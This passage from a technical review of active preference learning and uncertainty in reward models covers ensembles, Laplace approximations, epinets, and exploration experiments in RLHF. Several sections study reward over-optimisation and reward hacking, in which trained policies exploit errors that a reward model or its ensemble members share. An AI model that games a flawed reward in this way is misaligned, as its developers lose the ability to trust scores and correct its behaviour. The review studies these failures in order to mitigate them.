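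The researchers tested this on two simulated tasks with a seven-joint arm, giving it ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the four relevant features. Averaged over 20 such cases, the corrected prior scored 13.0% higher than the standard one after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in one case. The corrected prior also beat a method that kept the uncorrected posterior but chose questions only for their information about the neglected features, so correcting the belief helped more than redirecting the questions. The correction can do harm if the diagnosis wrongly labels a well-taught feature as neglected, because the robot then discards good information about it.

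In some conditions of a 12-person study, the robot also told participants which feature it was unsure about and asked them to focus on it. Both the corrected prior and the explanation improved the learned reward after ten questions, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers gave the robot the correct grouping of features and told participants which objectives to pursue, so the study did not test whether the robot could infer the grouping or learn people's own preferences. In simulation, the explanations could make learning worse. When only one feature was neglected, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because people who look at only one feature reveal nothing about how to trade it off against the others.

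### Uncertainty in the plan

An agent that has to move through the world to collect trajectories can't pick from a ready-made pool, so its movements determine what it can ask about. *UBP2* adds uncertainty directly to the score by which the agent plans. It trains several neural networks each for the reward, the dynamics and the long-term value of a state, and uses the disagreement within each group as the measure of uncertainty. The planner looks $H$ steps ahead and maximises

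$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\mu^r_t + \lambda_r\sigma^r_t + \lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big) + \gamma^H\big(\mu^q_H + \lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big),$$

where $\mu^r$ and $\mu^q$ are the predicted reward and value, and the $\sigma$ terms are the uncertainties about reward, dynamics and value. The agent adjusts the weights $\lambda$ as it learns. It takes the first action of the best plan and then plans again. For its questions, it ranks pairs from all the trajectories it has stored, favouring those with both a high predicted reward and high uncertainty about the reward. When its questions run out, it stops planning and follows a learned policy.

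On ten simulated manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with answers computed from the true reward, the full system's success rate averaged 76.1% over the course of training. Without any uncertainty terms or optimistic questions it averaged 62.6%, and two earlier methods that do not plan averaged 61.6% and 60.8%. When components were removed one at a time, the average fell to 69.3% without optimistic questions and 69.8% without dynamics uncertainty. Without reward uncertainty in the plan it was 75.5%, a negligible drop given five runs per task. So uncertainty about the reward helped mainly through the choice of questions. Asking about the pairs with the least predictable answers did badly by comparison, with a success rate of 0.1% on opening a door.

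The method also has a regret bound that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof assumes well-calibrated Gaussian processes and a perfect planner, but the experiments used neural networks.

### Information that cannot change the decision

Choosing questions by mutual information alone can waste them, because it ignores how good the trajectories are. Suppose a robot is certain that gravel and tarmac are both much better than grass and mud. Grass is equally likely to be better or worse than mud by 2.2, and gravel is equally likely to be better or worse than tarmac by 1. Comparing grass with mud yields 0.53 bits, and comparing gravel with tarmac yields 0.16. A robot that maximises information about $r$ will ask about grass and mud at least twice before it asks anything else, although it will never take either path. Meanwhile, its expected loss from picking the worse of gravel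 and tarmac stays at 0.5. A single question about those two would reduce that loss to 0.27.

Information about the size of a preference can be useless for choosing the better option. With a standard normal prior and the logistic link, if gravel beats grass in ten straight comparisons, the chance that grass is better is about 1 in 1,200. An eleventh comparison would still provide about 0.04 bits of information, nearly all of it about how much better gravel is.

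A *decision-aware* criterion replaces the reward in the mutual information with whatever determines the decision. If only the identity of the best path matters, the question about grass and mud gives 0 bits and the one about gravel and tarmac still gives 0.16. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) applies this to medical treatment, with clinicians comparing pairs of patient outcomes. The best treatment policy depends only on the proportion of patients of each type for whom the treated outcome is preferable, so the method picks the question expected to give the most information about that proportion, averaged over the patients of interest. Yang and Klabjan (2018), in *Bayesian active learning for choice models with deep Gaussian processes*, similarly look for a traveller's favourite flight itinerary instead of learning the whole utility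 function. Dueling posterior sampling partly shares this focus, since it only compares policies that are optimal under some plausible reward. Researchers have tested a similar method, double Thompson sampling, against information-maximising questions in language models.

Information about the best option still ignores the stakes, because with a careful enough rater, comparing two nearly equal paths can yield as many bits as comparing two very different ones. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) accounts for the stakes by defining the regret between two reward vectors as the utility lost, under the true vector, by following the trajectory that is best for the other. An agent could ask the question that most reduces the expected regret. Regret is also a better measure for experiments than the angle between the learned and true reward vectors, which the 2019 simulations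 used, because two vectors can point in quite different directions yet have the same best trajectory.

Looking only one question ahead is risky when a question is valued by whether its answer would change the robot's choice. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that gravel is better than tarmac, and each answer changes the odds by a factor of 9. One answer for tarmac reduces the odds from 19 to 1 to about 2 to 1, so the robot would still choose gravel, and the question appears to have no value. A second answer for tarmac would make the robot choose tarmac. The mutual information between the answer and the identity of the best path is positive from the first question, so it is a safer criterion for a greedy agent.

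All these criteria also depend on knowing which decisions the agent will face. If the gravel and tarmac routes both close for repairs, a robot that asked only about those two surfaces has to guess between grass and mud.

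## Posteriors over neural reward models

Posterior sampling and information-based questions both need random draws from the posterior, or at least its covariance. An agent can compute these when the reward is linear in a few hundred features. A neural reward model learns its own features, so every weight is uncertain, and a language model has millions or billions of them. Researchers therefore treat only a small part of the network as uncertain, or train several networks and measure how much they disagree.

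### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

A Gaussian over $d$ weights has a covariance matrix with $d^2$ entries. Pythia-70M, a very small language model, has about 70 million weights, so its matrix would have $4.9 \times 10^{15}$ entries and fill about 20 petabytes.

The posterior over a neural network's weights has many peaks, whereas with a linear reward and a logistic link it has only one. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged, so in a layer of 64 units every peak has about $10^{89}$ equivalent copies. Other peaks correspond to different reward functions. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, point out that the curvature matrix at the end of training can be unusable, because the loss may curve downwards in some directions. A Laplace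 approximation would give those directions a negative variance.

Markov chain Monte Carlo can reach the exact posterior in principle, but Osband, Wen and colleagues consider it too computationally intensive for large models (*Epistemic Neural Networks*, 2021).

### Ensembles and frozen prior functions

An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained on the same comparisons from different random starting weights. Each member is a rough stand-in for one draw from the posterior, and the standard deviation of the members' scores measures the uncertainty. Training computation grows with the number of members, so most ensembles have ten or fewer. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reduces this computation by freezing the language model and training ten small networks on its last-layer features.

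Random starting weights alone don't guarantee the right amount of disagreement among ensemble members. In a linear model with the usual penalty on large weights, the loss has only one minimum, so every member would end up with the same reward vector and the ensemble would show no uncertainty. Neural networks have many minima and usually keep some disagreement, but the amount need not match the uncertainty that remains given the data.

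A *prior function* addresses this. Each member's output is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed, randomly initialised one. Training adjusts the first network until the sum fits the answers, and the random part remains where there are no answers. In the example of the gravel and grass paths, comparisons change the members' rewards only along $(1,-1)$, so the members keep their different random values along $(1,1)$, as samples from a posterior should. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) gives the same reason for using prior functions, which is that the training loss reduces uncertainty only near the data. Dwaracherla and colleagues get a similar effect by penalising each member for moving away from its own starting weights.

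Osband and colleagues generalise ensembles to *epistemic neural networks*. Such a network has an extra input $z$, the *epistemic index*, which the agent draws at random. If the output changes with $z$, more data might resolve the uncertainty. An ordinary ensemble is the special case in which $z$ is the number of a randomly chosen member (*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*, 2023). To sample a reward function, the agent draws one $z$ and uses it for every response.

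Their own design, the *epinet*, adds a small network to a large one:

$$f(x,z) = \underbrace{\mu(x)}_{\text{large network}} + \underbrace{\sigma^L(\phi(x), z)}_{\text{small, trainable}} + \underbrace{\sigma^P(\phi(x), z)}_{\text{small, frozen}},$$

where $\phi(x)$ are features from inside the large network. The frozen term is the prior function. The agent runs the large network once per input and can then evaluate many values of $z$ cheaply. Osband and colleagues proved that for a linear model with Gaussian noise, an epinet trained with randomly perturbed labels converges to the exact posterior as the dimension of $z$ grows. There is no such proof for deep networks.

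Preference data cause a further problem for ensembles, because comparisons constrain only the differences between a member's scores, not their overall level. Suppose one member gives two responses scores of 5 and 4, and another gives them −3 and −4. Both score the first response higher by 1, yet the standard deviation of its score across the two members is 5.7. The remedy is a penalty that keeps each member's scores centred on zero, which *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, describes as crucial but often overlooked.

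### Laplace on the last layer

The last layer of a reward model computes a weighted sum of learned features. If all the earlier layers are frozen, the reward is linear again, and the Laplace approximation applies with $x$ as the difference between two responses' features. This treats only the final weights as uncertain. Cercola and colleagues' reward model has about 512 of them, so the exact curvature matrix has only about 260,000 entries.

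*RewardUQ* simplifies the matrix further by leaving out the factors $p(1-p)$, so the agent can add each new comparison without recomputing the earlier ones. As in the linear regression, the uncertainty then depends on which pairs were compared but not on which option was preferred.

Cercola and colleagues use the posterior to choose which two responses to compare. The first is the response with the highest utility in a random draw. For its rival, they score each candidate by

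$$J_\alpha = \alpha\, S_{\text{spar}} + (1-\alpha)\, S_{\text{var}},$$

after putting both terms on a common scale. $S_{\text{spar}}$ favours strong rivals, and $S_{\text{var}}$ favours rivals for which the posterior variance of the win probability is large. The mixing weight $\alpha$ therefore runs from pure exploration at 0 to exploitation at 1, although even at 1 the first response still comes from a posterior draw.

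They first tested the method with $\alpha = 0.5$ on the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimisation problem whose minimum lies in a narrow, curved valley. The only feedback is which of two points is better. In two dimensions, the neural method's final error was 44% lower on average than that of a Gaussian process method over five runs. Part of this advantage came from speed, because the Gaussian process completed only about 850 comparisons in the ten hours allowed. In ten dimensions it ran out of memory after 650, while the neural method completed all 4,000. In 50 dimensions only the neural method was feasible. They also varied $\alpha$ across 38 two-dimensional runs, and $\alpha = 0.5$ required the fewest comparisons to reach the minimum.

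They then trained a reward model based on Pythia-70M, using another reward model, PairRM, in place of human raters. The table gives the trained model's accuracy on new comparisons.

| How the method chose pairs | 1,400 comparisons (mean of three runs ± standard deviation) | 3,500 comparisons (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 56.1% ± 2.2 | 54.9% |
| $\alpha = 0$ | 59.6% ± 0.1 | 58.7% |
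| $\alpha = 0.2$ | 58.5% ± 0.8 | 58.9% |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 59.7% ± 1.4 | 61.6% |
| $\alpha = 0.8$ | 57.7% ± 2.6 | 61.5% |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 59.3% ± 0.1 | 63.5% |

Every version of the method beat random pair selection, but the language-model results are weak evidence about the best $\alpha$. With 1,400 comparisons, 0.5 beat pure exploration by 0.1 percentage points, far less than the variation between runs. With 3,500, the best value was 1. The researchers suggest that exploration matters less once the reward model is more certain, which is plausible, but a single run per setting isn't enough to confirm it. Guessing would score 50%, so all these reward models were weak, and the study did not train a policy on any of them. The posterior also captured only part of the uncertainty, because it covered only the last layer while training changed about 6 million weights.

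### Laplace on low-rank adapters

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) fine-tunes a large network by freezing each weight matrix $W_0$ and training two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it to give $W_0 + BA$. For a 512 × 512 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 8,192 parameters instead of 262,144.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, apply the Laplace approximation to these adapter weights, a method called *Laplace-LoRA*. They treat the network as linear near its trained weights, which gives a Gaussian distribution for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, with variance

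$$\Lambda(x,y) = g^\top \Sigma\, g .$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the adapter weights, and $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to them. Because the adapters sit inside the network, the posterior covers some of the uncertainty about the features as well as about their final weights. But the covariance is much larger than for one layer, and the agent needs a gradient for every response whose uncertainty it estimates.

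### Filtering in a small subspace

Another way to shrink the problem is to vary all the weights, but only in a few directions. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, write the full weight vector as $\theta = \theta_* + A w$, where $w$ has only 200 entries. They first train the network briefly on a small set of comparisons. The final weights become $\theta_*$, and the directions in which they moved most during training become the columns of $A$. Random directions also work, but need a larger subspace.

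The agent keeps a Gaussian over $w$ with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and updates it after each answer with an *extended Kalman filter*. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that the person chooses trajectory 2, $g$ its gradient with respect to $w$, and $V$ the assumed noise variance of an answer. With $y = 1$ if the person chooses trajectory 2 and $y = 0$ otherwise, the update in its basic form is

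$$k = \frac{\Sigma g}{g^\top \Sigma g + V}, \qquad m \leftarrow m + k\,(y - p), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - k\, g^\top \Sigma .$$

If $V$ equals $p(1-p)$, each answer adds the same Fisher information as in the Laplace approximation. The filter is fast because it uses each answer only once.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand and mazes. Each run used 60 simulated answers, and the reward model had two hidden layers of 64 units. The filter predicted held-out preferences at least as well as four alternatives, including an ensemble, and trained about five times as fast as an ensemble of five. It was more than 40 times as fast as Markov chain Monte Carlo on the last layer. Of the rules for choosing questions, only mutual information did at least as well as random choice with all five methods.

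Despite the better posterior, policies trained on the different methods' reward models performed about equally well. They roughly matched policies trained on the true reward or did slightly worse. With labels from crowdsourced human raters, no method predicted preferences well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to disagreement between raters, which a Gaussian can't represent because it has only one peak. They also leave open whether 200 directions are enough for a reward model the size of a modern language model.

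### A network that outputs the posterior

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a network to output a posterior directly. Its input contains $N$ example comparisons besides the responses to be judged, so it can adapt to new preferences without any change to its weights. For each response it outputs a utility $u$ and a confidence score $s$. The probability that the person prefers response 1 to response 2 then has the distribution $\text{Beta}(\mu\tau, (1-\mu)\tau)$, where

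$$\mu = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_1-u_2)}}, \qquad \tau = 1 + \log(1+e^{s_1}) + \log(1+e^{s_2}).$$

The mean $\mu$ is the usual logistic prediction, and $\tau$ controls the width. At $\mu = 0.8$, the standard deviation is 0.18 for $\tau = 4$ and 0.06 for $\tau = 40$. The only uncertain quantity is the choice probability for this pair, so the method needs little extra compute apart from processing the longer input. However, the separate Beta distributions don't provide a reward function that an agent could sample and use to rank many responses.

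Training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}[\log z] + \frac{\lambda}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{Beta}(\mu\tau,(1-\mu)\tau)\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big),$$

where $z$ is the probability of the observed answer. The researchers proved that if the network could choose $\mu$ and $\tau$ freely for each pair, the optimum would be $\tau = 2 + N/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $N = 8$, this is 82, the value for a uniform prior updated on 80 answers, although the loss contains only one. Repeating the calculation for a pair on which people's answers split gives the same $\tau$. An ideally trained network would therefore report the same confidence for every pair with the same number of examples, so $\tau$ depends more on the designer's choice of $\lambda$ than on how much the network knows.

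The mean adapts well to example preferences. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model scored 70.2% without any examples, so the main gain is adaptability. The researchers also reversed a fraction of the example preferences and checked whether the same fraction of the network's decisions on moral dilemmas reversed. The average gap between the two fractions fell from 0.099 with 8 examples to 0.076 with 64. On safety data with 32 examples, removing the KL term worsened a similar measure from 0.10 to 0.25. These tests evaluate the network's decisions, not whether $\tau$ is right.

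Hong and colleagues also used the model as a reward for training a language model in mathematics. The language model then solved 53.8% of test problems, compared with 51.4% when trained with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% when trained with a program that checked the final answers. With $\lambda = 0.5$ instead of 0.1, it solved only 50.2%.

### Testing the uncertainty

The usual test is *calibration*. When a well-calibrated model predicts a 70% preference for one response in each of a set of pairs, people choose that response about 70% of the time. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between predicted and actual shares. *RewardUQ* compared a last-layer Laplace approximation, a method that randomly switches off network units, and two kinds of ensemble. All four had calibration errors below 0.1.

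Upper and lower bounds on a prediction can pass a calibration test simply by being far apart. *RewardUQ* therefore also uses a score that rises when a model is confident and right, and falls when it is confident and wrong. No method always scored best. The choice of starting network mattered more than the choice of method, and the last-layer methods did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model.

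The calibration of single predictions can't separate noise in people's answers from uncertainty about their preferences. A predicted 50% preference for gravel over grass may come from a posterior concentrated at 50%, meaning that people are indifferent, or from one split equally between 90% and 10%. The two posteriors give different *joint predictions*, which assign a probability to each combination of several answers, here two answers to the same question.

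| Two answers | Known indifference | 90% or 10%, equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Gravel, gravel | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| One of each | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Grass, grass | 0.25 | 0.41 |

If the first answer is gravel, the model in the middle column still predicts 50% for the next one, while the model in the last column predicts 82%. A standard score for such predictions is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If people choose gravel 90% of the time, both models have a loss of 0.69 on single answers. On ordered pairs of answers, the last-column model, which represents uncertainty about the preference, has an average loss of 1.16, and the middle-column model has 1.39. If people are indifferent, the last-column model's loss on pairs rises to 1.65 while the other's stays at 1.39, so the test also penalises a model for being uncertain when 50% is the right prediction.

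Osband and colleagues proved that a model can have a small loss on single predictions and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas a small loss on joint predictions guarantees near-optimal decisions. Random inputs are a poor test of joint predictions when there are many features, because the label for one input rarely helps predict the label for another. They therefore use *dyadic* sampling, which draws two inputs and tests the model on repeated labels for those two.

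On ImageNet, a large image-recognition dataset, an epinet had a much lower joint loss than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark for joint predictions on artificial data, found that prior functions were crucial to ensembles' performance. Dwaracherla and colleagues trained an ensemble and a single network on 40,000 simulated preference comparisons each. The two had similar losses on single answers, but the ensemble's joint loss was much lower. Their exploration experiments rely on good joint predictions, which a test of single predictions would not have measured.

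### Penalising uncertainty in deployment

During exploration, it is useful to ask about responses whose reward is uncertain, because the person's answer will correct any mistake. Once developers use the reward model to train or steer a language model, mistakes usually go uncorrected, and the search for high scores favours responses that the reward model overrates. If 100 responses are equally good and their scores have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1, the top score is about 2.5 too high on average. With 12,500 responses, it is about 3.9 too high.

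Yang and colleagues give an example of *over-optimisation*. A language model trained too long on a reward model was asked for a company that gives back to its community, and its answer kept repeating phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The reward model scored this answer 7.1, while a larger reward model used as a stand-in for human judgment scored it −0.9.

Yang and colleagues try two penalties for uncertainty, one based on the standard deviation and one on the variance:

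$$\tilde r = \hat r - k\sqrt{\Lambda}, \qquad \tilde r = \hat r - k\,\Lambda .$$

Here $\hat r$ is the ordinary score and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the answers used to train a 70-million-parameter one, and also evaluated the results. For each of 1,000 prompts, a language model generated 12,500 responses, and the small reward model picked the best of $n$.

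Without a penalty, the large model's rating of the chosen response first rose with $n$ and then started to fall. Laplace-LoRA penalties reduced this problem considerably, and the variance version was perhaps slightly better. Averaging an ensemble's scores clearly beat using a single reward model, and adding the penalty to the ensemble improved results further. The larger reward model is only a substitute for human judges, so the study can't detect errors that both reward models make.

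Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the bonus and the penalty from one formula. RLHF usually maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the trained language model and the original. If the reward is uncertain, they replace it with

$$\tilde r_{\pm} = \pm\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\pm r/\beta}\big], \qquad\text{which for a Gaussian is}\qquad \mu \pm \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} .$$

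The plus sign comes from averaging over the posterior in a Bayesian model of control, and the minus sign comes from assuming that an adversary may shift the reward distribution in the worst direction but is penalized for doing so. Both versions approach the mean as $\beta$ grows, and the pessimistic version approaches the lowest score in the ensemble as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. Averaging the members and taking the minimum, which researchers had proposed separately, are therefore limits of the same formula.

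Suppose eight of ten members score a response 4 and two score it 0, for a mean of 3.2.

| $\beta$ | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Pessimistic, Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| 1 | 3.78 | 1.54 | 1.78 |
| 0.25 | 3.94 | 0.40 | −2.49 |

In the last row, the Gaussian formula gives a score below that of any member because the members' scores form two clusters rather than a bell curve. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the formula as a default for small ensembles, which have too few members to show the shape of the distribution. Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. With five members, the estimate is typically off by about 71%. The paper is theoretical and does not test whether $k = 1/(2\beta)$ works better than a tuned value.

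More recent experimental support comes from outside language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines disagreement within an ensemble with disagreement between human annotators, and gives less weight to unreliable rewards. On simple decision problems and simulated robots, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with nine other methods and remained competitive when rewards were well specified.

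### Errors that all members share

An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree about it. The members usually learn from the same comparisons and start from the same language model, so they can easily make the same mistakes. If raters preferred long answers, every member will learn to overrate length, and they may barely disagree about a long, empty answer. Yang and colleagues cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that a policy can over-optimise all members of an ensemble at once.

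Suppose each of five members makes errors with variance $\Lambda$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The average disagreement between members, measured as a variance, is $(1-\rho)\Lambda$, while the error variance of their mean score is

$$\Lambda\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{5}\right).$$

If the members' errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$, their disagreement captures only a tenth of each member's error variance, and averaging five members removes only 8% of that variance. Adding members makes the estimate of the disagreement more precise but doesn't reveal the error they share. Yang and colleagues combine Laplace-LoRA with an ensemble and assume that the members' errors are independent, so for five members with equal variance $\Lambda$, they use $\Lambda/5$ as the variance of the average. At a correlation of 0.5, the correct value would be three times as large.

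A single network with a Laplace posterior has a similar blind spot. If a frozen language model gives a correct answer and a fluent wrong one the same features, their feature difference is zero, so the last-layer posterior predicts a tie with no epistemic uncertainty, whatever the data. Methods that let more of the network vary should have less of this problem. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which ensembles of adapters reduced over-optimisation about as well as ensembles of full models, while last-layer ensembles helped little. But a bias in the raters' answers affects all these methods alike.

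Optimisation can make errors shared by all ensemble members more important. A penalty on disagreement steers the language model away from responses that the members score differently, but it does not lower the score of a response they all overrate. Such responses are increasingly likely to be selected as optimisation continues. Asking people about the selected responses can expose these errors, even when the posterior has no remaining uncertainty.

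## Does uncertainty-guided exploration pay in language models?

In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues tested whether choosing better questions reduces the number of answers a reward model needs. For each prompt, the small language model Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate responses, and an agent picked two for comparison. A simulator scored both with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro, then chose one at random, with probabilities given by the logistic link. After every batch of 32 answers, the agent updated only its own reward model. To measure progress, the researchers had the agent's reward model pick the best of 100 new responses and calculated the *win rate*, which is how often the simulator would prefer that pick to an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

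They compared four rules for picking the two responses:

- *Passive exploration* takes two at random, which is the usual practice.
- *Boltzmann exploration* uses a single reward model with no measure of uncertainty. It draws each response with probability proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the predicted reward, so at a small $\tau$ it nearly always picks top-scoring responses.
- *Infomax* uses an ensemble of ten. It takes the pair for which the members' predicted choice probabilities have the largest variance.
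- *Double Thompson sampling* draws one ensemble member and takes the response that member scores highest, then draws again until it gets a different response.

Double Thompson sampling works like the two draws in dueling posterior sampling, except that it never asks for a comparison between two identical responses. It performed best, matching the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000 questions while using about a tenth as many. It also needed far fewer questions than Boltzmann exploration, the best rule tested that used only a single reward model.

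Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The researchers say this is because it keeps refining its estimates of responses that earlier answers have already shown to be poor. It is similarly wasteful to compare grass with mud when the robot will only ever take gravel or tarmac.

On one prompt, uncertainty estimates helped double Thompson sampling correct a mistake that Boltzmann exploration did not. The simulator rated response A slightly above response B, by 57.5% to 42.5%. At some points during training, both methods' reward models ranked B higher. The ensemble's uncertainty range still included the correct order, and double Thompson sampling eventually chose A. After 40,000 questions, Boltzmann exploration still ranked B higher.

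### Tenfold savings with a larger model

Two years later, many of the same researchers at Google DeepMind trained the language model as well. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, 200,000 training prompts and a simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their best method repeats these steps:

1. The current language model writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
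2. For each prompt, the agent computes the predicted preference for all 120 pairs under each of 100 ensemble members. It picks the pair with the largest variance, as infomax does.
3. The simulator chooses between the two responses, again with logistic noise.
4. The agent updates the reward model and the ensemble.
5. It then updates the language model, using the reward model's predictions.

One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which gave the person no real choice because both mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which are different answers.

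In step 5, the training signal for a response is $p - \tfrac12 + \varepsilon$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that it beats the other response. A positive signal makes the response more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Without $\varepsilon$, the signals for the two responses in a pair would sum to zero. This small constant, which the researchers call an *affirmative nudge*, makes the sum slightly positive. Earlier online methods improved before collapsing. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse but reduced performance, whereas the nudge prevented the collapse without reducing performance.

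With fewer than 20,000 choices, the full method matched the win rate that ordinary offline training reached with 200,000.

### Separating online training from uncertainty

The tenfold saving combines the effects of two changes to offline training, which collects all its comparisons from the original language model, fits a reward model once and then trains the policy. The new method collects comparisons from the current language model as it improves, and chooses them by uncertainty.

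Asghari and colleagues included two intermediate methods that help separate these effects. Periodic training retrains the original model on all the comparisons so far after every 25,600 choices, then collects the next batch from the resulting policy. Online training updates both models after every 64 choices. Like the full method, it generates 16 responses per prompt and uses the nudge, but it selects the pair to compare at random. The full method also replaces the reward model's linear last layer with a small neural network, but this change did not help the other methods. The difference in performance between online training and the full method therefore comes mostly from using uncertainty to select pairs.

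All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and the full method did best. Asghari and colleagues call the gains from online training and from uncertainty enormous, but they quantify only the total. Researchers already knew that collecting comparisons in several rounds works better than collecting them all at the start, so a developer could get part of the tenfold saving without estimating uncertainty.

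The simulator also makes the task easier than it would be with people. It follows the same logistic link as the reward model, its preferences never change, and its errors are independent across questions. The researchers also used it to calculate the win rates, so a policy that exploited the simulator's mistakes would score higher.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold gain, with a million choices under the new method matching a billion offline. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

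$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of each method, where $n$ is the number of choices and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The offline data end at about 200,000 choices, so the projection extends that curve to 5,000 times as many.

The projected gain is sensitive to the exponents. If both curves have this form, the gain grows as a power of $n$. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If $b$ were 1.8 times as large instead, the gain at a million choices would be about 230.

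The formula also assumes that the win rate keeps rising towards 100%. In the 2024 experiments, every method's win rate appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of their reward models. If the new method levels off too, the curve will overestimate its win rate with a million choices.

### Why the variance rule worked the second time

Infomax performed worse than double Thompson sampling in a 2024 study, but a variance rule that is essentially the same as infomax gave the best results in a 2026 study. These findings are consistent, because the 2026 study compared the variance rule with random pairs and did not test double Thompson sampling, which might have performed better again.

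There are also two reasons to expect the variance rule to do better in the newer experiment. In 2024, the candidates always came from the same unimproved language model, so poor responses kept appearing and infomax kept selecting them for comparison. In 2026, the language model learned to avoid poor responses, which removed many of the useless comparisons before the rule was applied. Several of the language model's updates also contrast the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, so training benefits from information about poor responses as well as the best one.

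The variance estimates were probably also better in 2026. Assuming independent Gaussian predictions, a variance estimated from ten ensemble members is typically off by about 47%, and one estimated from 100 members by about 14%. In 2024 the rule picked the largest of 4,950 noisy estimates per prompt, which favours pairs whose variance is overestimated by chance. In 2026 it picked the largest of 120 more accurate estimates. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that results stopped improving at about ten members, but they tested this with double Thompson sampling, which needs random draws but no variance estimates. An experiment that varied the candidate pool and the ensemble size separately could show which difference mattered.

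### When random pairs are just as good

Other researchers found no advantage over choosing pairs at random. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. They used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The change in a response's log-probability relative to the original model serves as an implicit reward. In the online version, the comparisons are between responses from the current model.

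The active method first picks the prompts on which the model's responses have the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. It did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, whether the judge was a weak reward model, a strong one or a GPT-5 family model. Each cycle of asking and updating took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

We can infer little from this result about methods that use a posterior. High entropy means the model's responses vary a lot, not that their rewards are uncertain. A large difference in implicit reward means the model already predicts a clear winner, so the preference label tends to add little information. Oh and colleagues list using a single selection rule as a limitation. But they also suggest that responses from a current, well-pretrained model are already so informative that random pairs work well,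 and this argument would apply to other selection rules too.

Pairs with a large predicted difference in quality may still be useful for training a policy, even if they reveal little about the reward. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps a probabilistic estimate of each response's quality and introduces two rules that favour such pairs. Training models on the resulting datasets gave strong results with fewer annotations. A clear contrast between a good and a bad response may be a good training example, so the best pairs for learning a reward are not necessarily the best for training a policy.

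Oh and colleagues also found that, with the weak judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons even though their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10%. For the two-billion-parameter Gemma model, random selection reduced benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because training collapsed in some runs. The active method kept the average change below half a point. Its clearest benefit was more stable training in a model prone to collapse, which win rates alone would not have shown.

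### How the reference policy explores

Theoretical work also gives reason to doubt that language models need uncertainty estimates. A *greedy* method uses only its best estimate of the reward, so in the two-path example, one mistaken answer could make the robot take gravel forever. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the usual penalty for departing from the original language model prevents this kind of failure.

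With $1/\eta$ as the weight of the penalty, the goal is to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the *reference policy*, usually the language model before preference training. A larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. The best policy is

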